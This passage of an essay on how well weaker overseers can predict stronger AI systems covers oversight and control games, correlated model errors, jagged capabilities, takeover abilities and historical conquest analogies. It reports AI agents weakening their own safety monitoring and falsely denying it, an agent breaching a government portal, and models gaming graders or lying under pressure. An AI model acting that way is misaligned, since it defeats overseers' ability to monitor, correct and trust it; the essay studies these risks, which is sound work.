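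Anyone who knows the strategy can predict every winning move by an opponent who also knows it, however intelligent the opponent is. A player who faces a total of 6 has no winning move, so their choice is harder to predict. But all four options lose against correct play, so as in tic-tac-toe, the remaining unpredictability doesn't affect the result.

The other four games are more complex. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In the third game, an overseer inspects code for a hidden fault, and in the fourth, a role-play, a monitor tries to keep an AI system under control. The table shows how skill in each role changed with general ability, and the estimated success rate when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

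| Game | Overseer's skill | Other side's skill | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays about the same | 51.7% |
| Code inspection | Barely rises | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Role-play | Rises | Stays about the same | 9.4% |

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below its opponent has an expected score of 9.1%. Three of the rates are close to this, partly by coincidence, because the games differ in slope and in which role is easier. The debate rate is much higher only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

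The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. In an even game where general ability translates fully into skill, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps gives the overseer a 24% chance at each, or 5.8% overall. If the overseer's role is easier by the equivalent of 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time. Intermediate overseers therefore help only when the overseer has the easier role.

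All these success rates are extrapolations, since the strongest model's general rating was only 274 points above the weakest's. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have plateaued in some of the games.

An overseer can win without predicting anything. A villager may catch the killer in a contradiction that nobody foresaw, and a debate judge hears all the arguments before deciding. The stronger side can also succeed without making surprising moves. In the code game, smarter models did better because they more often produced a fault that worked. Overseers were no more likely to notice working faults from weaker models than those from smarter ones.

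### Estimating how capable a newer model is

Forecasting the result of such a contest requires knowing how good the stronger model is. This is hard to measure when a benchmark is saturated, meaning the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined whether a model's solutions to easy problems reveal how it will do on harder ones.

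The researchers chose problems that the three strongest older models had all solved, and kept only correct solutions. A language model judge compared a newer model's solutions with those of older models of known ability. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate the newer model's ability, then checked the estimate against the model's results on harder problems in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

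For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the typical error was about 0.5 units on the study's scale of ability, compared with about 1.2 units for the assumption that each new model was as good as the average older one. The errors of the pairwise comparisons didn't grow detectably in any of the four fields as the new models' lead over the strongest older one increased. Errors did grow for three other methods, including one that scored each solution separately. Comparisons may work better because a judge can see that one solution is more skilful than another without knowing how good either is in absolute terms.

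This supports the gradual view, but the study had only eight new models in each half-year, so it could have missed a modest decline. It also varied the gap between the new models and the older ones, not between the new models and the judge. A much weaker judge might not have been able to follow the solutions.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out long chains of thought before answering. In mathematics, it rated all five between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low, while its typical error for three ordinary models from the same period was still about 0.5. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the typical error from 2.5 to about 1.8 units, though with so few models this could be chance. The judge had only seen how ordinary models' solutions related to their ability, and that relationship evidently didn't hold for models that worked in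 a new way. The reasoning models were also much better at mathematics, so the size of the gap may have contributed.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

A judge can also underrate a stronger model by treating its own wrong answers as correct. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used several models' answers as the key for marking other models' multiple-choice tests. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. This matches Dunning's explanation of why people underrate perfect test scores.

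The judges overrated weaker models because they made some of the same mistakes as those models. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

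Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they agree on 91%, κ is about 0.52. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

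Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and harder questions explained little of the increase. Similarity distorted judgments of which model was better. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

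Another strong model should therefore be more useful than a weak one for predicting a strong model's mistakes. A test of newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) supports this. It compared the errors models made when choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from one company, Google, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models (ones anyone can download).

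Differences in accuracy explain only part of that drop. The leading models were wrong about 11% of the time and the small ones about 34%, which limits the correlation to about 0.49, according to a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. The actual correlation was far lower, so the small models' mistakes would have predicted the leading models' mistakes poorly.

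A model that makes the same mistakes as another is good at anticipating its answers but bad at checking them. Gorbett and colleagues examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, they will both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2%, because they would both accept 4% even if their errors were independent. Among the 15 models in the study, choosing partners from different families reduced the correlation by about that much, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, it didn't fall at all. When accuracy matters most, a less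 similar but weaker checker may be no improvement.

### What people expect of a model

People usually decide whether to trust a model with a task after seeing how it handles other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected data on how people generalise from one task to another. They found that people's expectations follow predictable patterns, but the models' abilities didn't always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them.

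Suppose users trust a weak model only with simple tasks, which it gets right 98% of the time. After watching a stronger model solve difficult problems, they trust it with everything, and it is right 90% of the time. If a correct answer gains one point and a mistake loses 20, the weak model gains an average of 0.58 points per task and the stronger one loses 1.1. The stronger model could do more harm even if it were better at every task, because its users failed to predict where it would go wrong.

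These people overestimated how far a model's success would extend, whereas the judges of the early reasoning models underestimated it. The direction of the error seems to depend on what the observer has seen. Impressive answers may lead people to expect too much elsewhere, while a judge that knows only older models may not realise what a new kind can do. The 2024 results may be out of date, since Vafa and colleagues expected generalisations to change as people learned more about language models.

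### Forecasting a stronger model's answers and behaviour

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether other models' answers were correct. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It learned from the past answers of eight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

When the predictor judged answers by Llama3-70B, a much larger model, it was right 82% of the time. This is only slightly better than always predicting success, since Llama3-70B answers about 78% of such questions correctly. A more informative measure is how often the predictor gives a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. It did so 85% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama3-70B's own confidence in its answers. Across six target models,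 the predictor's figure ranged only from 85% to 89%. It was lowest for the largest model, so size may have had a small effect.

The predictor could see which option the target had chosen before judging it, which raised its accuracy by about seven percentage points compared with seeing only the question. Even without the answer, it was predicting whether the target would succeed, not what a stronger model would write. As in Arbital's chess example, an observer may be able to predict the result without predicting the steps.

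Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came closer to forecasting actions. They measured how often models showed behaviors such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and how this varied between situations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, to forecast the rates in new situations after seeing the target model's record in others. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

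The targets included three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without extra reasoning, and six smaller ones. Averaging the paper's figures for each target gives Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts a correlation of 0.31 for the leading models and 0.30 for the smaller ones. It was a mediocre forecaster, but no worse at predicting the more capable models. The targets' descriptions of their own behaviour were much less useful, with an average correlation of 0.04.

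The comparison excludes some tests on which leading models behaved almost identically in every situation. Such behaviour is easy to forecast, but a correlation doesn't measure how well it was forecast. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, in which case their behaviour elsewhere could be less predictable.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models can be easier to predict. An observer used some of a model's responses to forecast others, such as its probability estimates to forecast its decisions at given betting odds. More capable models were more consistent across topics and ways of framing the question, so the observer needed less information about each new setting. Strong chess players are easier to predict than weak ones for a similar reason, if the predictor has seen enough of their games.

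A predictor that can look inside a model can be very simple. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear classifiers on a model's internal activity just before it began to write. Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the classifiers confidently predicted the model's final answer to 37% of questions on average, with few errors. The method worked better on larger models but worse on longer responses, which suggests that long pieces of work would be harder to predict.

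A wider gap clearly lowers a weaker model's chances of winning and makes its mistakes less like the stronger model's, but it affects these forecasts much less. The forecasts depend far more on the kind of behaviour. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts with those of a simpler method that averages how other models behaved in the same situations.

| Behaviour | Average of other models | Claude Sonnet 4's forecast |
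|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Answering correctly, by subject | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when a user objects | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Treating demographic groups differently | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Breaking rules during multi-step tasks (one of two tests) | −0.09 | 0.04 |

Averaging works well when models respond to the same features of a situation, such as an unusually difficult subject, but fails when each model has its own tendencies. Neither method was useful on the last test. A forecaster who did well on one row of the table would have little reason to expect to do as well on another, even with the same target.

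Xiao and colleagues' predictor also gave more accurate probabilities for new models than for new kinds of questions. After it was trained on exam questions, its probabilities were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size that was not used in its training. On trivia questions, the error rose to about 10 points. Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the trivia data brought the error back to 3 points.

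## What AI systems in use show about uneven abilities

A single rating describes most chess players fairly well but would describe the leading AI systems of late 2026 badly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, also tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in Epoch's November 2026 round met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

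Current AI systems have a jagged capability profile: they are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others that seem similar or easier. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea in a study of management consultants. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. On another task, which required combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The tasks seemed similar in difficulty, so the consultants could not easily tell where GPT-4 would fail.

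Models have improved enormously since then without becoming even. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that the unevenness is likely to last. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the 2023 study, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds.)

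### Where the leading models fail

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgment.

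In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Someone who knew only their index scores would have expected similar averages.

The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects how Epoch chooses tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it removes tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will understate how well models do the whole job. But models also score low on other tests of paid work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI work with a professional's on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Fable 5, an earlier model, did at least as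 well as the professional on 15.8% of them.

The leading models also have different strengths from one another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on their benchmark, which covers 11 fields from chip design to law, but did badly at software engineering. Knowing where one model fails is therefore not enough to predict where another will.

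### A widely believed conjecture turns out to be false

Specialists in the field where a system is strongest are the best judges of how surprising it is there. One recent test came from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps by the usual methods. Decades of work had produced only tiny improvements. Computer scientists had come to assume that no method could lower either exponent, and they used this assumption as evidence that many other problems are hard too.

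An internal Anthropic model found a method that refutes both assumptions. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the method, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, and the list would need about 10^376 numbers to save half. Although the result was very surprising, programmers who never hear of it will lose almost nothing, because the constant factors are also enormous and the old methods remain better in practice.

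Few specialists expected the result. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) publishes a draft that one of the blog's writers had left unpublished for about two years. He called both conjectures widely believed and thought that 3SUM had no faster method, partly because many people had looked for one and failed, though he noted that this wasn't mathematical evidence. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, which Vassilevska Williams wrote with Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and others, calls the 3SUM hypothesis central to the field. Another recent paper is titled *3SUM Is Really Hard* (2026), though this is partly a pun on real numbers.

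The method was more familiar to them. Researchers already knew how to convert both problems into multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, when only some entries of the answer are needed. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 calculates every entry. The model's method follows a version of that algorithm but skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this kind of shortcut with other formulas and failed, while the model succeeded with one from 1981.

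Vassilevska Williams had also been convinced that some related conjectures from 2019 were false, and had told her students how one might refute them. After seeing the proof, she concluded that two prompts to a publicly available Claude model, starting from a student's notes on the failed attempts, would have been enough to find it. Her conclusion makes the gap between the specialists and the model seem small, partly because she already knew that the approach would work and which old paper to give the model.

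In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) still call the route surprising. Researchers usually use matrix multiplication as it is, and few had gained anything by changing its inner workings. Within six weeks of the announcement, Chan and colleagues had adapted a 2010 technique into a different 3SUM method that avoids matrix multiplication and takes about five pages to explain. They also extended it to finding five, seven or any larger odd number of entries that add up to zero, a case that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to improve.

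These specialists failed to predict the discovery, but they could follow it and soon went beyond it. This supports the gradual view of unpredictability. However, they had learned from the announcement that a faster method existed. Without that knowledge, they might have assumed for many more years that there was nothing to find.

Understanding a proof can also be much harder than it was for 3SUM. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had spent years working towards a proof and had hoped for this conclusion, but she said the text felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". A computer had checked the proof,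 so specialists could be confident that it established the conjecture before they understood how. This is close to Vingean uncertainty, except that the specialists could read every step.

### The attack on HAWK

Cryptographers build systems on problems they believe are hard. HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers. Nobody had deployed it yet, but it had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

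Cryptographers had reason to expect this kind of result, though not this particular attack. Candidates go through long public reviews because some of them have hidden flaws. In 2022, human researchers broke two others, Rainbow and SIKE, after years of study. A forecaster could therefore have given every surviving candidate some chance of failing without knowing how the attack would work.

Two years of review showed that HAWK could withstand the people who had tried to break it, with the time and tools they had. The review was weaker evidence that HAWK could withstand an attacker with different abilities. The same problem affects any safety record a system has built up against less capable opponents.

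### Abilities that matter in a conflict

An agent is strategically unpredictable only if it surprises others in ways that affect what they can do or what happens to them. An unexpected proof, for example, doesn't necessarily put anyone at a disadvantage. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists six abilities that could give an AI system a great deal of power if it far surpassed humans in them.

| Ability | What it could let an agent do |
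|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent, and so improve its other abilities |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Recruit supporters and influence organisations |
| Hacking | Take control of computers, money or infrastructure |
| Technology research | Develop powerful new tools |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence and resources |

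Mathematics isn't on the list, although it can contribute to hacking and technology research.

Strategising depends partly on forecasting, and AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

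An agent at this level shouldn't be able to see much further ahead than a team of professional forecasters, but it could still see much further than most people it might deal with. The contests also leave out an important part of strategy, forecasting how opponents will react to one's own moves, because most of their questions concern events that the forecaster can't influence.

Long-range planning looks weaker, at least when success is hard to define. In Epoch's tests, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. A planner with those habits should be fairly easy to anticipate, even if it knows far more than its opponent. The models do better when the goal is clear. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of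 computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from older models. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. In chess, that would correspond to a lead of about 100 Elo points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the most effective methods also made its claims less accurate.

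Much of the models' persuasiveness came from how quickly they could produce relevant information. You could therefore predict that such a model would try to persuade you with many facts and supposed facts, but not which ones it would choose. Knowing this might make you check them more carefully. Current models may be considerably more persuasive, and a short political conversation is a poor guide to what an agent could do over months of contact with someone.

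AI systems have made much clearer progress in cybersecurity. AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, uses a simulated corporate network to judge whether they can mount new kinds of attack on well-defended systems. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault interrupted the last one, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of them. Pass-or-fail scoring can make gradual progress look like a sudden leap, because a model that almost completes an attack may get the same zero as one that barely starts.

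OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model got a full score on another security test, ExploitBench. *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cyber line* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers Astra the first model able to find several flaws in real software and combine them without help, so the company limited access to the strongest version.

Of the abilities tested here, hacking is probably the most likely to produce surprises that matter. It is a case of strong uncontainability because defenders don't know all the flaws in their own systems. They need to find a new flaw before the attacker does or limit the damage from exploiting it.

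### Can mathematics alone produce strategic surprise?

There is a good case that superhuman mathematical ability alone would be strategically harmless. Proving a theorem doesn't persuade anyone or take control of a computer, and once somebody publishes the theorem, everyone can use it, including the people it surprised. A researcher who can't predict any line of a model's proofs might still know that the model will botch their research plan.

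The history of the 3SUM result makes this separation between domains less convincing. An Anthropic employee asked the model to check and improve cryptographic constructions that depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, undermining the assumption behind the constructions. It produced 16 million tokens of text in the session, perhaps a hundred long books, without human input. An observer who knew the model's instructions would probably have predicted better constructions or a list of their errors.

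If governments and companies had already adopted HAWK, the mathematical discovery behind the attack on it would have weakened digital signatures they relied on every day. An attacker who kept the discovery secret would have had a large advantage without being especially good at persuasion or planning. Mathematical discoveries can therefore cause strategic surprise when people have built something important on a problem they only assume is hard.

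Bostrom argues more generally that one exceptional ability can lead to others. For example, a system exceptionally good at strategy might arrange for human researchers to work on increasing its intelligence. An agent could also pay for skills it lacks or use other software that has them, much as the two amateurs in the freestyle chess tournament used computers to make up for their weaker play.

However, a plan that passes through several domains can fail in any of them. Imagine an agent that is certain to make some mathematical discovery but then needs to complete three practical steps, each with a 40% chance of success. The whole plan works only

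0.4³ = 0.064

or about 6% of the time. A defender who knows nothing about the mathematics could still stop the plan at one of the practical steps, where the agent is no better than they are.

A strong ability may also open many routes. If the agent could try ten such plans, at least one would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.064)^10 = 0.48

or about 48%, assuming that the plans succeed or fail independently. In reality, the first failed attempt might alert the defender and make the rest much less likely to work. An agent with one great strength and several ordinary weaknesses is therefore most dangerous when it can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

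This makes the average capability gap a poor guide to strategic surprise. An agent slightly better than us at everything may have no single advantage large enough to make a new strategy possible, while an agent worse than us at most things could surprise us badly if it is very strong in one area where we have no defence. The amateur who beat superhuman Go programs won in roughly this way, by exploiting one weakness that the programs couldn't detect.

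### Surprises from agents that aren't superior overall

AI agents also do unexpected things that don't require them to be more capable than their supervisors. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

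OpenAI described two more cases later in October. ABC News (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the agents might merely have pursued their tasks too persistently, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

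In the monitoring cases, the uncertainty was partly about what the agents would treat as their task and what they thought they had permission to do, so it was not quite Vingean uncertainty. Someone playing Deep Blue knows that it is trying to win and will stay within the rules of chess. A predictor can be wrong about how an agent understands its task and permissions even when the agent is less capable, just as a manager can fail to foresee that a new employee will misunderstand an instruction.

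Uneven abilities can make such misunderstandings more harmful. An agent with poor judgment and little technical skill might want to remove an obstacle but be unable to. If its technical skill improves faster than its judgment, it can act on more of its mistakes.

Developers may also fail to notice what their agents are doing. According to *Outsiders catch 3,700 agents a lab couldn't see* (Linford, 2026), independent researchers found about 3,700 agents, which called themselves OpenAI agents, posting some 18,000 messages on a public wiki. OpenAI hadn't known about them. Developers can't learn from behaviour that nobody has recorded, so their forecasts may seem more accurate than they are because they miss some of their own errors.

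We can't tell from the 19 published cases how often OpenAI's agents behave unexpectedly, because the company chose which cases to publish and the list doesn't give the number of ordinary sessions. Even if only one session in ten million went badly wrong, ten million sessions a day would produce about one serious surprise a day.

Developers can guard against some of these surprises without predicting each one. If an agent has no access to the controls for its own monitoring, developers don't need to predict which routine instruction it might misread as permission to switch the monitoring off. This protection is weaker against an agent that is very good at finding flaws in software, because the agent may find a way around the restriction.

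## Historical and evolutionary cases of small gaps with large effects

People who think that even a small lead in intelligence could produce unimaginable strategies often cite human dominance over chimpanzees and the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. In both cases, the winners' advantage looks small by some measure, such as brain size or weapons, yet the result was extremely one-sided.

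### Similar brains, incomparable results

Human brains are around four times as large as chimpanzee brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that size explains little of the difference in what the two species can do. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, into a modern human, the change would probably have taken much less time. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain processes information, and that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output.

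He also considers the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had soon stopped being useful, each gain in efficiency should have led to a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, brains grew, which suggests that better ways of thinking made still more thinking worthwhile.

According to Yudkowsky, humans can grasp some concepts that chimpanzees can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven. If he is right, a chimpanzee couldn't foresee a plan that depended on such a concept, and no explanation would help. This gap would differ in kind from the one in the air conditioner example, because a person from the eleventh century could learn to understand an air conditioner.

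The difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees is fairly small, and they have evolved separately for only a few million years, yet the capability gap between them is enormous. The comparison is good evidence that a modest change in design can produce a huge difference in performance, but we can't infer from it how baffling an agent that performed only modestly better than us would be.

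The comparison between humans and chimpanzees also can't show where prediction breaks down, because every species between us and our last common ancestor is extinct. Each generation presumably understood its parents fairly well, so many small steps must have added up to the present gap. If we could test these extinct species, we might find that their ability to foresee human plans declined steadily with evolutionary distance from us, or that it dropped sharply at some point, perhaps where language appeared.

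### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, explains the leap differently. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced well as chimpanzees, which depended little on technology, science or passing on culture. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at all three. Evolution couldn't select for skills because they would help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others even when their group gains a lot.

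On this account, a trait can improve suddenly when nothing has been selecting for it. But AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve more smoothly. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also argues that we can't infer a sudden leap in AI from human evolution.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, responds to Christiano in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills and very roughly estimates the chance that each is the main reason. He gives 45% to a lack of direct selection for the skills, which fits Christiano's account best, 40% to the skills being of little use without other near-human abilities, and 15% to their being too complex for other animals to acquire. He also suspects that we wouldn't have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees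 before seeing any example of it.

In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reader compares the human leap to the progress of an imaginary student who wants to become a great physicist. The student learns a lot of physics, including the mathematics it requires, and then picks up abstract algebra much faster than a typical beginner. Someone who tested only the student's algebra would see a sudden jump, even though tests of their physics would have shown steady progress. Similarly, an observer who had tracked how accurately our ancestors copied each other's skills might have been less surprised by later technology than one who had tracked only their tools.

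### Knowledge that no single brain contains

Stout and Hecht (2017) describe two kinds of explanation for why human culture is so much more complex than that of other species. One, which they call "individual cognition", is that humans evolved greater individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, a leading advocate of a different emphasis, argues that people succeed largely because they learn from others and inherit knowledge that nobody could work out alone.

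Copying skills slightly more reliably can greatly increase how much knowledge a group retains. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on this effect. If each generation has a 90% chance of correctly copying a skill from the last, the skill survives for 10 generations on average. At 95% it survives for 20, and at 99% for 100. A group that invents one new skill per generation would end up with about 10, 20 or 100 skills, depending on which of these rates it copies at.

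This curve is steep but has no sudden jump. A reader of Ngo's post points out that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house. A group that gets better at copying may therefore pick up skills one after another.

The gap between individual humans and chimpanzees is also hard to measure fairly. Boesch (2020) objects that researchers often compare humans with chimpanzees kept in unfavourable conditions. Wild chimpanzees use tools for many purposes, and both species develop their skills through experience as they grow up. Researchers who ignore upbringing may mistake a difference in experience for a difference in intelligence.

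Yudkowsky accepts that the more of our success we attribute to writing or a large population, the less we can attribute to better brains. But he doubts that communication alone would be enough. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra.

He also considers whether learning to share knowledge was a one-time gain. Suppose the success of a population of 100 million depends on how much of their thinking its members can combine. With no sharing, each person has only their own thinking. Combining 1% of everyone's thinking gives them a million people's worth, and perfect sharing gives them 100 million people's worth. The first 1% multiplies the total by a million, and the other 99% multiplies it by only another hundred. An agent that shared knowledge perfectly might therefore gain much less over us than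 we gained over chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. AI systems could copy themselves and transfer whole skills, which people can't do. He also notes that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if most of the benefit had come from the first step.

If accumulated knowledge explains most of the human advantage over chimpanzees, a person raised without it might be a much more predictable opponent for them. That person would have the same brain as other humans but lack most of the tools and plans that chimpanzees can't anticipate.

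### A thousand Spaniards and their allies

People on both sides of the conquests had much the same brains. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes take over a much larger state. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire between 1519 and 1521, and Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire about a decade later. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

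Kokotajlo thinks technology was important but not sufficient. Armoured soldiers could still be killed, gunpowder was scarce, and Afonso's enemies had weapons much like his own. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spanish did. He therefore also credits the invaders' strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes mostly to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

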